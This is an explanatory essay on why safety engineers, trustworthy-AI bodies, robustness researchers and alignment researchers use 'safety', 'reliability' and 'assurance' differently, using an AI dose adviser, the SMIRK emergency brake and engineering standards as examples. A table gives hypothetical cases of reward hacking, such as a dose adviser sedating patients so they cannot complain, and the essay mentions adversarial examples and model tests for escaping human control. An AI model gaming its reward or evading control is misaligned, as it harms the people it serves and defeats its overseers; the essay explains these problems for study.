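# Why AI safety, assurance, trustworthiness and reliability researchers misunderstand one another

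## Who are these communities, and how did they come to share a vocabulary?

Four communities supply most of the common vocabulary for making artificial intelligence (AI) systems dependable. Safety engineers come from the aviation, nuclear, rail, medical device and car industries, and they study whole products in the places where people use them. The trustworthy-AI community, a mixture of researchers, standards bodies and officials, defines good AI by a list of properties such as fairness, transparency and accountability. Robustness and reliability researchers work in machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from data, and measure how well a program performs when its inputs change or when it repeats a task. Alignment researchers try to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, often with very capable future systems in mind. All four communities use the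 words "safety" and "risk", but they learned them in different decades and from different employers.

### A syringe pump and its dose adviser

A syringe pump is a bedside machine that pushes a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. Suppose a hospital adds an AI dose adviser trained on the records of earlier patients. It uses a new patient's weight, age and blood tests to propose a rate, which a nurse accepts or changes.

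The model is the trained network inside the dose adviser. The system also includes the pump, the alarm, the nurse, the pharmacist who fills the syringe and the hospital's rules about who may override what. In *An Introduction to System Safety* (2013), Nancy Leveson, an aerospace engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, used a spacecraft valve to illustrate why the difference matters. An engineer can work out the valve's reliability, which is the probability that it will meet its specification over time and under given conditions, but can't say whether the valve is safe without knowing what it is connected to. Leveson's *Software Safety* (1987), a teaching module for software engineers, applies the same reasoning to programs, which can be unsafe only inside a hazardous system. For example, a dose adviser running on old records in a laboratory cannot overdose anybody.

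A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to harm. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a syringe pump set to the wrong dosage rate. Risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. If the pump runs at ten times the intended rate, the risk is much greater with morphine than with salt water because the harm would be more severe. Having a second nurse check every change lowers the risk by making the harm less likely.

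Either failure or harm can also occur without the other. A component fails when it does not do what its specification requires; harm is what happens to the patient. If the adviser's screen goes dark and the nurse sets the rate by hand, the adviser has failed but the patient is unharmed. If the adviser states its doses in milligrams per hour but the pump reads the number as millilitres per hour, the patient gets the wrong dose even though both meet their specifications. Leveson's real example is the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander. Every part worked as specified, and the problem arose from the interaction between the sensors on the landing legs and the software that shut down the engines. Making a system more reliable can even make it less safe. A pump that stops whenever a reading looks doubtful delivers the drug less reliably but may be safer, unless the patient needs the drug to stay alive,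 in which case stopping is also a hazard.

### Safety engineers

These distinctions came out of missile accidents. McDermid and colleagues date safety engineering to around 1950, and Leveson describes how system safety became a separate discipline. When the American Atlas and Titan missiles were developed in the 1950s, each engineer was responsible for the reliability of one component or subsystem, and many problems where these parts connected went unnoticed. Four of the 71 Atlas F missiles blew up in their silos during testing within eighteen months of entering service. The Air Force had usually blamed accidents on pilots, but these missiles had no pilots. Investigators traced a large share of the losses to design, operations and management.

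The Minuteman missile was the first weapon whose contract required a formal system safety programme. In 1962 a group of practitioners chartered their own society in California. According to the International System Safety Society, they did so because the existing professional bodies gave system safety too little attention.

Software became a safety concern in the 1980s. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) examines six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which a computerised radiation therapy machine massively overdosed patients, killing some of them. In a 1987 module sponsored by the US Defense Department, Leveson complained that few software engineers had any training in safety and warned that making a program more reliable would not by itself make it safe.

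Someone outside the design team, such as a military customer or a regulator, usually requires this work. A regulator may expect a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the product is acceptably safe for a given use. The results appear in engineering journals and at conferences such as SAFECOMP, but much of the field's knowledge is in industry standards, which differ between aerospace and health care.

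### Robustness and reliability researchers

Machine-learning researchers came to the subject by discovering how easily a good model can be made to fail. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took an image *x* that a network *f* classified correctly and searched for the smallest change *r* that would produce a chosen wrong label *l*, so that *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, with *x* + *r* still a valid image. In one set of photographs, these changes made the network classify every image as an ostrich. They found a change that was hard to see for every sample they tried, on every network they studied.

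They named the altered images adversarial examples, and two of their results explain the attention that followed. First, a network still classified about half of a set of handwritten digits correctly under random noise so heavy that a person could hardly read them, but it got none right after a deliberate change about a sixteenth the size. Second, many altered images also fooled networks trained separately on different data, so the fault was not limited to one model. The equivalent test for the dose adviser changes a blood reading by less than the laboratory's measurement error and checks whether the proposed rate jumps.

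*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) credits Szegedy and colleagues with first observing such perturbations, as is customary. Biggio and Roli (2017) object to this custom in *Wild Patterns*. Security researchers were already fooling spam filters with a few well-chosen edits in 2004, and they held a workshop on such attacks at a leading machine-learning conference in 2007. Biggio and Roli are right that the security work came first; the 2013 work by Szegedy and colleagues began the research on deep networks. They add that the newer research rediscovered things the older field had already explored at length, which makes this an early case of researchers in neighbouring fields not reading each other's work.

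The 2013 paper came from researchers at Google, Facebook and universities in New York and Montreal, and no customer or regulator had asked for the result. This mix of company and university funding is typical, as is publishing through preprints and the large machine-learning conferences.

### Alignment researchers and "Concrete Problems"

Alignment research began with worries about machines that did not yet exist. In the 2000s, two small institutions, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, studied what a machine much smarter than its makers would pursue and how anyone could make that match what people want. Most of the work was philosophical or mathematical and had little to do with the machine learning of the day.

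*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* linked AI safety to ordinary machine learning in June 2016. Amodei, Olah and four colleagues from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley thought that talk of superintelligence tended towards needless speculation, and proposed to study accidents in systems that researchers could build and test. They defined an accident as a case where a designer has an objective in mind but the deployed system produces harmful and unexpected results.

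"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" sorts accidents by where the design goes wrong. The designer may write down the wrong objective, which leads to side effects and reward hacking. The objective may be right but impractical to check often, which is the problem of scalable oversight. Or the objective may be fine but the system fails because it experiments dangerously while learning, or because the world no longer resembles its training data. The paper illustrates all five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot, and the dose adviser could illustrate them equally well.

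| Problem | The cleaning robot | The dose adviser |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knocks over a vase because that is quicker | Brings blood pressure to its target and damages the kidneys, which the objective leaves out |
| Reward hacking | Disables its own vision so that it finds no mess | Earns reward for few complaints of pain, and sedates patients too deeply to complain |
| Scalable oversight | Cannot ask about every stray object whether someone owns it | Gets a pharmacist's verdict on one suggestion in fifty |
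| Safe exploration | Tries a wet mop on an electrical outlet | Tries an unproven dose on a patient to learn the effect |
| Distributional shift | Uses office habits on a factory floor | Moves from the adult ward to the children's ward |

Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, credit *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) with setting the field's early technical agenda. The paper also helped fix the meaning of "AI safety", which Amodei and colleagues treated as the popular name for reducing accident risk. They defined accidents relative to what the designer intended, whereas safety engineers define them by harm, regardless of anyone's intentions.

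In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) compared the 2016 paper's definitions of five safety problems with real cases. In one, an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. The software had not identified her as a pedestrian, a failure that fits the 2016 definitions. But the US National Transportation Safety Board gave the cause as an inadequate safety culture. Uber's managers could review how their test drivers behaved but rarely did, and none of the five problems covers that lack of oversight. Raji and Dobbe chose a handful of cases to match the definitions, so they can show that the definitions leave something out, but not how often the omission matters.

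Companies and philanthropists pay for much of this research. Paul Christiano, one of the six authors, had a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks. Alignment researchers publish preprints and conference papers like other machine-learning researchers, but also argue in public on their own website, the Alignment Forum.

### The trustworthy-AI community and its neighbours

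The trustworthy-AI vocabulary came out of public administration. On 8 April 2019, a group of experts advising the European Commission presented *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. The guidelines call for AI that is lawful, ethical and robust, and they set seven requirements: human oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy, transparency, non-discrimination, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The technical robustness and safety requirement covers resilience, security, safety, accuracy, reliability and reproducibility. It therefore groups safety with reliability, two properties that Leveson had been distinguishing since the 1980s.

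This community typically asks how a system affects the people it is used on. For example, it asks whether the adviser proposes worse doses for patients who are under-represented in the old records, whether a patient can find out why the rate changed, and who is responsible for a mistake. Public authorities commission much of the work, which appears as guidelines, standards and checklists. The European group turned its list into a self-assessment tool in July 2020. The community's academic researchers meet at the FAccT conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

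AI ethics studies the moral questions that AI raises, including discrimination, privacy and the distribution of power. AI security studies how attackers subvert AI systems and how defenders can stop them. Both fields overlap with the four communities, which also overlap with one another. For example, distributional shift, the last problem in "Concrete Problems", was already a standard topic in robustness research. Ilya Sutskever and Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the 2013 paper on adversarial examples, both appear in the acknowledgements of the 2016 alignment agenda.

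### How the vocabularies met

Some people noticed the clash in vocabulary early because they belonged to two groups. Francis Rhys Ward had worked on a safety-engineering programme at York and was moving to a doctorate at Imperial College London on how AI can learn human values. In the University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020), Ward wrote that engineers who assure real autonomous machines and researchers concerned with smarter-than-human AI meant different things by "AI safety". Ward also described a DeepMind scheme in which "assurance" meant monitoring and controlling a system in operation. Safety engineers use the word for justified confidence in a claim about the system, and for the work of producing that confidence. The mismatch caused few problems while one group worked on cars and the other mostly on game-playing programs and thought experiments.

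General-purpose models ended that separation. McDermid and colleagues say the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 triggered worldwide concern about the safety of such models. After government summits in Britain and Korea, 16 developers agreed to publish safety frameworks. Most of these frameworks deal with what a model can do regardless of who uses it, such as helping to make a biological weapon or escaping human control. McDermid and colleagues call this "upstream" safety, and call the engineers' study of a product where it is used "downstream". Google DeepMind had already borrowed the engineers' term "safety case" for one of the safeguards in its framework. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 then regulated general-purpose models and high-risk uses in one law. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote a 2023 paper in which Laura Weidinger and colleagues said that generative AI was forcing the old divisions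 between ethics and safety research to collapse.

The engineers' methods were harder to transfer to AI than their vocabulary. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the main reason: software safety engineering relies on people having written the program's control structure explicitly, whereas a large network learns its own and stores it in numbers that nobody can readily interpret. An engineer can trace a wrong rate in the pump's own software to a line of code, but the adviser's model has no such line.

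The wording matters in practice because, as Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue, a field's boundaries affect what its members read, who works with whom and which experts governments consult. Suppose the hospital now builds its dose adviser on a general-purpose language model. The developer has tested whether the model will help with weapons or escape human control, and reports that it is safe to release. A machine-learning researcher supplies a robustness score on altered patient records, and an official's checklist covers transparency and non-discrimination. The hospital's safety engineer still needs to know how often the pump will run at the wrong rate, and who will notice when it does.

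## What do safety engineers mean by a safe system and by assurance?

Safety engineers call a system safe when it is free from unacceptable risk of harm in a stated context of use. In *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, Fearnley and Habli (2025) describe this as a dominant definition in industry and add that it contains a value judgement, because no universal standard sets how much risk is acceptable. When a hospital tells its regulator that the dose adviser is safe, it is making a claim about particular patients, pumps and nurses. Assurance means giving the regulator good reasons to believe that claim.

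### An emergency brake and its hazards

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a complete set of such reasons, published because researchers had few complete sets to study. SMIRK is an automatic emergency brake for cars that runs only in a simulator. Its radar detects objects on a collision course. When a collision is less than four seconds away, a neural network checks the camera image for a pedestrian. A "safety cage" of further checks then rejects images that look unlike the training images or that break simple rules, such as that pedestrians must be on the ground. If the network detects a pedestrian and the image passes these checks, SMIRK brakes at full power.

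The engineers first specified what SMIRK was and where it would work. It assists a driver who stays in charge of the car. Its operational design domain, meaning the conditions it has to handle, is a single-lane country road with clear markings, in clear daylight, at up to 70 kilometres an hour, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. Their later findings cover only these conditions, so they don't apply to a wet street at night.

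Next they held a workshop to identify hazards and found two. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, or it might brake hard for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking.

Engineers then rate each hazard by how likely and how severe the harm is. In the car industry, they also rate controllability, which is the driver's chance of preventing the harm. If the car fails to detect a pedestrian, the pedestrian will probably die unless the driver brakes. Ghost braking can also kill, and the driver has almost no chance to counteract it. It therefore needs at least as much attention, even though it is the less obvious hazard.

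### Four ways to search for hazards

A workshop was enough for a brake with one function, but engineers use more structured methods for larger systems. *Hazard analysis methods of digital I&C systems* (Teikari, 2014), a review for the Finnish nuclear industry, compares Leveson's newer System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) with three methods that are decades old: the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), fault tree analysis, and failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA).

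| Method | What the engineer does | What it could find in SMIRK | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | Pairs guide words such as "no", "more" and "less" with each quantity in the design | Braking that is too weak | Unsafe logic that works as its designers intended |
| Fault tree analysis | Works down from one bad event to the combinations of causes that produce it | A missed pedestrian due to a radar fault or a camera fault | Causes and bad events that nobody thought to include |
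| FMEA | Works up from each way a part can fail to the effect on the whole | A brake valve that sticks | Harm from parts that interact badly when none has failed |
| STPA | Maps who or what controls the system, and asks when each command would be unsafe | A driver who relies on the brake at night, outside its design domain | How likely each scenario is, which it does not estimate |

Fault trees also let engineers calculate. Teikari's example is a tank that needs water for four hours and has two pumps, either of which can supply enough. The tank runs short only if pump A and pump B both fail, and each pump has four possible causes of failure:

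shortage = (A1 or A2 or A3 or A4) and (B1 or B2 or B3 or B4)

Multiplying this out gives 16 pairs of causes, any one of which leaves the tank short. If each cause has a 1% chance of occurring and all eight are independent, one pump fails with probability 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, and both fail with the square of that, about 0.16%. If one of the four causes is a power cut and the pumps share a power supply, the chance of losing both rises to about 1.1%, seven times as high. Engineers call the loss of both pumps to a single power cut a common-cause failure. Such failures can undo the benefit of a spare pump, and the calculation includes this one only if the analyst knows about the shared supply.

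STPA has four steps. Engineers list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. They draw the control structure, which can include managers and regulators as well as software and operators. They look for commands that would be unsafe to give, withhold or mistime. Finally, they work out what could cause each unsafe command, such as a controller having a wrong picture of what the machine is doing.

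In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), Leveson describes a comparison of HAZOP and STPA at a fertiliser plant. An experienced HAZOP team studied the plant before it opened and recommended 436 actions. The team still didn't notice that the design lacked a requirement to shut a gas valve when another unit tripped, and that omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team then studied the same design without knowing about the fire. It had fewer than half as many people, took less than half the time, and found the missing requirement. This is good evidence that STPA can catch design errors that a careful HAZOP overlooks. But it comes from one plant, and Leveson, who invented STPA, says that scientific comparisons in the process industry are only beginning.

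### Safety requirements and integrity levels

Engineers turn each hazard into safety requirements. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes these from ordinary system requirements, which state what the customer wants a product to do. For example, one system requirement for a self-driving car is to get into the correct lane for its turn. The matching safety requirement is not to cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake, speed up or swerve too sharply. SMIRK's main safety requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. This covers both missed pedestrians and ghost braking, where the car brakes with no such collision imminent.

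A safety function is an action that keeps a system out of danger, such as SMIRK's braking or a pump's automatic cut-off. Its integrity level is how dependable it has to be, given how much risk it must remove. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, has four levels, with level 4 the strictest. The standard defines these levels on two scales, and which one applies depends on how often the function is needed.

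| Level | Called on at most once a year: chance of dangerous failure each time | Called on more often, or working continuously: dangerous failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 million hours |
| 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 10 million hours |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 100 million hours |
| 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 billion hours |

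Summaries of the standard often give only one of these scales. Khlaaf, for instance, describes the levels as probabilities of failure on demand, which fits a rarely used emergency shutdown but not a controller that runs all day. Levels apply to safety functions, so a "level 3 sensor" is at best shorthand for a sensor suitable for a level 3 function. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, uses a different scale, from A to D. For a potentially fatal hazard in everyday driving, it requires level D if the driver can hardly avert the harm and level B if the driver can easily avert it.

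The figures in the table apply most directly to random hardware failures, such as worn valves or chips damaged by radiation. Engineers can measure how often these happen across thousands of identical parts. Software failures are systematic, which means they come from a design mistake that only a change to the design can remove. Every copy of the software contains the same mistake, so adding a second copy doesn't protect against it as it would against a worn part. For software, IEC 61508 therefore prescribes increasingly rigorous methods of development and checking as the level rises.

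Teikari goes further and argues that nobody can put a probability on a software failure, because a program is either correct or incorrect. That is too strong, because the situations that expose a permanent mistake arise by chance. Testers can therefore estimate how often the mistake will show up in a given use, although ordinary testing cannot practically confirm the lowest rates in the table. A more serious objection for AI is Khlaaf's point that the rigorous methods depend on a system's design determining its behavior, which is not true of a model that learns.

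### Evidence and the safety case

The evidence for SMIRK came mostly from tests. Borg and colleagues simulated 4,928 scenes with pedestrians and 100 with simple shapes such as cones and cubes. They kept three of their eight pedestrian figures (a child, a woman in business clothes and a male construction worker) out of training and development and used them only for the final check.

SMIRK's detector had to find at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres, miss no more than 7% within 50 metres, and raise a false alarm in no more than one image in 1,000. The engineers took the 93% from a worked example in published guidance and then checked in simulation that SMIRK could meet it. So the tests could show that SMIRK met its targets, but the engineers needed a separate argument that the targets were strict enough.

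In the final check, SMIRK's detector alone raised about twice as many false alarms as the requirement allowed. With the safety cage's image check switched on, false alarms within 80 metres fell from 330 to 23, well inside the limit. But the image check also rejected real pedestrians, and the number of images in which SMIRK missed a pedestrian within 80 metres rose from 210 to 2,972. SMIRK still met every requirement, so it passed the final check.

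In the published results, 2,546 of the 2,762 additional misses were images of the construction worker, presumably because he looked unlike anyone in the training images. With the image check on, SMIRK missed him in almost 4% of images and the woman in about 0.1%. A single limit for all pedestrians concealed this difference, which matters because road workers spend more time near traffic than most people.

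Engineers assemble such evidence into the structured argument of a safety case. The SMIRK group followed Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method that researchers at York published in 2021. Its six stages cover the scope of the argument, the safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification and the installation in the wider system, and together involve 34 documents, data sets and other items. The argument is roughly that the requirements address the hazards, the data represent the road, the trained model meets the requirements on images that were not used to train it, and it still meets them inside the car. A reviewer can challenge any of these claims. The argument for SMIRK covers only its machine-learning component, in the simulator, and Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should ever use SMIRK in a real vehicle.

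McDermid and colleagues say that this way of working has served aviation and health care well. The developers do much of the analysis because they know the design, but other people review it, and these reviewers must be more independent when the product could do more harm. Leveson is more sceptical. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft was lost over Afghanistan in 2006, the official review found that the assurance work had concentrated on showing that the aircraft was safe rather than looking for what might be unsafe in its design. Writing a safety case can become a defence of a finished product, and by then a serious flaw is very expensive to fix. Leveson proposes analysing hazards before there is a detailed design to defend. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because McDermid and colleagues also want the safety case started early.

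The argument also has to stay true after the product goes into use. In 2014 a reactor at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands exploded during a restart. Its designers had relied on tests showing that the catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm the reactor. The catalyst's composition later changed, but nobody repeated the tests, even though similar incidents had occurred at other Shell plants. Leveson recommends recording the assumptions behind a hazard analysis and watching for changes that make them false. For SMIRK, such a change might be a new camera, or drivers starting to rely on the brake after dark. Engineers continue this monitoring until the product is retired. They plan the retirement too, because nurses may be out of practice at setting the rate themselves when a ward switches off its dose adviser.

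### Why safety is not reliability

The Moerdijk plant had an automatic protection system that worked as specified. When the liquid in a vessel rose too high, the system closed the outlet to the flare, where the plant burned off waste gas, so that liquid could not get in. But this also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it, and the reactor exploded. A system that closed the outlet every time the liquid rose too high would be perfectly reliable, but it would still be unsafe because the specification itself was dangerous.

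A railway signal can be unreliable but safe. Engineers commonly wire signals to turn red when the power or a cable fails, so a signal that breaks down every week makes passengers late, but the trains stop. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2012), Leveson calls such designs fail-safe and concludes that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. Dobbe (2025) gives an example involving AI in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*. Weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying can remain safe because pilots get live measurements and train for sudden changes.

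Stopping is not always safe, as with a pump that keeps a patient alive. Reliability also matters a great deal when people depend on a safety function. The integrity levels in IEC 61508 are partly reliability targets, but only dangerous failures count towards them.

Computer scientists who study dependability draw the same distinction. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and Landwehr divide dependability into five attributes:

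- Availability is readiness to deliver correct service.
- Reliability is continuity of correct service.
- Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment.
- Integrity is the absence of improper alterations to the system.
- Maintainability is the ability to undergo repairs and modifications.

The red signal rates well on safety but badly on availability and reliability. "Integrity" here means that nobody has tampered with the system, whereas an integrity level in IEC 61508 concerns how dependably a safety function works.

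Engineers also disagree about the word "failure". For Leveson, a part that meets its specification has not failed, so the Moerdijk protection system did not fail. For Avizienis and colleagues, a system also fails if it follows a specification that did not adequately describe what the system was for, so by their definition the protection system did fail. The events in the reactor are the same on both accounts. Engineers also use "fault" and "error" differently. In Avizienis and colleagues' 2004 taxonomy, a fault causes an error, which may lead to a failure. Khlaaf uses a different international vocabulary, in which an error comes first and a fault is how it shows up in the software, so two engineers can describe the same bug with the two words reversed.

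### Safe when nothing has failed

Safety engineers traditionally asked what would happen if something broke, and assumed that a working system was safe. That assumption is hard to keep for cars that rely on cameras and AI, because a detector can have no faults and still not recognise a person. Car engineers now ask separately whether the system is safe when everything works as designed, which they call the safety of the intended function.

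SMIRK shows why. Borg and colleagues ran the complete system through 25 planned scenes with a pedestrian. It started braking as early as possible in all of them, but the car still hit the pedestrian in two. In one, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards the car, which was travelling at about 58 kilometres an hour and barely slowed before the collision. No part had malfunctioned, so to reduce this risk the engineers would have to change what the system does, for example by limiting the car's speed where someone might step out, or narrow the conditions in which drivers may use it.

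ISO 21448, which became a full international standard in 2022, sets out how to do this for cars. Engineers look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour, such as low sun or an unusual posture, and test whether the system copes with the ones they know about. Then they search for dangerous situations that nobody has thought of and estimate how likely drivers are to meet the ones that remain. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the design and start again. The standard covers reasonably foreseeable misuse but not deliberate attacks, which security specialists handle.

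In December 2024, ISO published ISO/PAS 8800, which gives guidance specifically for AI in road vehicles. It is a publicly available specification, which ranks below a full international standard. AMLAS, which applies to machine learning in any industry, is also guidance, not law. Borg and colleagues point out that a standard such as ISO 21448 sets only high-level requirements for a safety case. Each company has to decide how to gather the evidence and how to argue that it has enough.

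## What does "trustworthy AI" require?

The trustworthy-AI community treats safety as only one of the properties a system needs. A hospital with a safety case for the dose adviser would therefore still have to show, for example, that patients' records stay private.

### Three official lists

The seven requirements that the European expert group published in 2019 later shaped EU law, while the United States chose voluntary guidance. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk management framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI: validity and reliability; safety; security and resilience; accountability and transparency; explainability and interpretability; privacy; and fairness, which includes managing harmful bias. NIST treats "valid and reliable" as the base for all the others, so an adviser that gets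 doses wrong is not trustworthy even if it is private and transparent.

ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022), a vocabulary from two international standards bodies, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". ISO/IEC JTC 1, the two bodies' joint committee on information technology, arrived at this wording by collecting contributions and looking for what they had in common. The definition is broad enough to apply to a database or a company as well as an AI system. The vocabulary lists 15 characteristics of trustworthiness as examples and states that different ones matter in different industries.

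| Property | EU expert group (2019) | NIST (2023) | ISO/IEC (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Part of "technical robustness and safety", with a fallback plan for when something goes wrong | A characteristic of its own | One of the 15 examples |
| Reliability | Part of "technical robustness and safety" | Paired with validity as the base for the rest | One of the 15, with two definitions |
| Robustness | Part of the same requirement, and also a general condition beside "lawful" and "ethical" | Contributes to validity | One of the 15 |
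| Fairness | A requirement, together with diversity and non-discrimination | A characteristic of its own | Not among the 15 |
| Explanation | Part of transparency | A characteristic, together with interpretability | Not among the 15 |

NIST uses the ISO/IEC definition of safety, by which a safe system does not, under defined conditions, lead to a state that endangers life, health, property or the environment. The "defined conditions" resemble the operational design domain of the SMIRK brake. But the definition leaves out how much risk is acceptable. Taken literally, it would make every morphine pump unsafe, because a patient on morphine is always in some danger. Safety engineers avoid this problem by requiring only that a system be free from unacceptable risk.

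ISO/IEC's vocabulary gives a general definition of reliability that matches the one engineers use, which is performing as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. For cybersecurity, it defines reliability as "consistent intended behaviour and results". An engineer can turn the general definition into a failure rate, but would have to add a time period and conditions to do the same with the cybersecurity definition.

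ISO/IEC and NIST both define robustness as the ability to maintain performance under a variety of circumstances. An earlier ISO/IEC vocabulary for AI required this under "any" circumstances, which no real system could achieve. NIST adds that a robust system should minimise harm to people in unexpected settings, so its idea of robustness overlaps with safety.

### What kind of goal is a list?

A list of properties can be used to show that one system is better than another only if the better system is at least as good on every property and better on at least one. Most real choices don't meet this condition. Suppose a hospital is choosing between two AI advisers. Adviser A scores 9 out of 10 for transparency and 4 for privacy, while adviser B scores 6 for both. A has the higher average, 6.5 against 6, but B has the higher lowest score, 6 against 4. Measuring either property more carefully would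 not settle whether the hospital should compare averages or lowest scores.

NIST's guidance supports both rules. NIST describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics, which favours B. It also tells organisations to balance the characteristics and says that some matter less in a given setting, which could favour A. NIST accepts that analysis can reveal a trade-off without showing how to resolve it, because the resolution depends on the values at stake.

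Safety engineers face trade-offs too. SMIRK's image check reduced false alarms but made the brake miss more pedestrians. Both kinds of error injure people, so engineers can at least estimate which setting would injure fewer. Privacy and transparency have no such common unit, so someone has to decide how much of one is worth giving up for the other.

### Privacy against auditability

The European Commission's requirements for trustworthy AI include privacy and accountability, and accountability includes auditability, which lets outsiders assess a system. Privacy and auditability can conflict. If a patient receives too much morphine, an investigator trying to find out why needs the patient data that the AI adviser used, the version of the model, the rate it proposed and what the nurse did next. A log with all this for every dose is also a detailed medical record of every patient, which a thief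 or a curious colleague could read.

*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that plan and act through software tools, recommends masking or minimising personal information in logs where necessary. This can protect patients, but it can also make mistakes harder to investigate. Removing names barely hinders the investigator, but the only 97-year-old on the ward is still easy to recognise. Removing ages and blood results protects patients better, but the investigator cannot then rerun the model to see whether it repeats the mistake. If the hospital also removes ethnicity, nobody can use the log to check whether the adviser gives some ethnic groups worse doses.

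The hospital can reduce the conflict by replacing names with codes, storing the key elsewhere and letting only investigators open the log. It still has to decide how long to keep the log. Deleting it after a month limits the damage from a leak, but if a patient's kidneys fail a year later, investigators will have no log to examine. The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the automatic logs of high-risk systems for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise. Patients could reasonably disagree about how much longer to keep them, depending on whether they fear exposure or have already been harmed.

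### Trusting and relying

Some philosophers object to the word "trustworthy" itself. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier distinguished trusting people from merely relying on them. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours could tell the time by them. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed his neighbours, but he would not have betrayed them, because they were relying on his habits rather than his goodwill. In *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), Katherine Hawley replaced goodwill with commitment. To trust people to do something is to believe that they are committed to doing it and to rely on them to meet that commitment. On this account, a nurse who has promised to check the pump at midnight can betray a patient's trust, but the pump can't, because it has made no commitment.

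Mark Ryan applied these ideas to AI in *In AI We Trust* (2020), with the European expert group as a main target. Ryan concluded that people can rely on an AI system but cannot trust it, because it has no feelings towards anyone and nobody can hold it responsible for what it does. He also worried that calling a machine trustworthy draws attention away from the responsibility of the people who make and use it.

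The best reply comes from C. Thi Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), which argues that people can genuinely trust objects and feel betrayed when they fail. A climber who trusts a rope, for example, has stopped asking whether it will hold. This describes well how a busy nurse might come to use a dose adviser. But it doesn't remove Ryan's worry about responsibility, because nobody can hold a rope to account either. Nguyen's account also suggests that more trust is not always better, since a nurse should stop checking the adviser only if there is good evidence that checking is unnecessary.

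Most of the official requirements can be read as conditions for justified reliance, so Ryan's objection doesn't defeat them. ISO/IEC's definition requires only expectations and a way to verify that a system meets them. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) interprets the AI Act similarly. On its reading, a system is trustworthy in a particular use to the extent that it functions correctly there, judged against requirements set in advance.

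Ferrario and Hatherley also describe how reliance can stop being justified without the user noticing. Over several months, a nurse learns which of the adviser's suggestions need a second look. Then the manufacturer retrains the model, and the same patient data produce a different dose. The nurse's experience now applies to a model no longer in use. Notices about every small update would hide the important ones, so Ferrario and Hatherley propose telling users only about changes that pass a set threshold.

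### Trustworthiness in research papers

In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined how researchers use the word "trustworthiness" at two conferences, FAccT and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). They found 241 papers from 2018 onwards that mentioned the word, excluded six extended abstracts, and kept the 43 papers that did more than mention it, for example by defining or measuring trustworthiness.

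They found seven themes in how these papers understood trustworthiness:

- transparency
- benchmarks, audits and compliance
- people's tendency to see machines as human
- ethics, including fairness and respect for what users intend
- effects on society, regulation and accountability for harm
- justified reliance on a system's reliability and technical robustness
- established models of trust and official definitions

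Mehrotra and colleagues see a fundamental tension between transparency and demonstrated reliability. Suppose one tool for recommending drug doses uses a short formula that a pharmacist can check by hand, and gets 3 doses in 1,000 wrong, while another uses a neural network that nobody can explain, and gets 1 in 1,000 wrong. Someone who bases trustworthiness on transparency would choose the formula, while someone who bases it on demonstrated reliability would choose the network.

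The case for using the network to set doses is strong if its trials included patients like the hospital's. Doctors already prescribe drugs that nobody fully understands, because trials have shown that they help. But a pharmacist who can follow the formula may notice when it doesn't fit an unusual patient, and can't tell from the network's error rate whether the network fits that patient. Mehrotra and colleagues point out that in criminal justice, fair procedure and legitimacy matter as much as accuracy. A defendant may be entitled to reasons for a decision even when the system's error rate is low.

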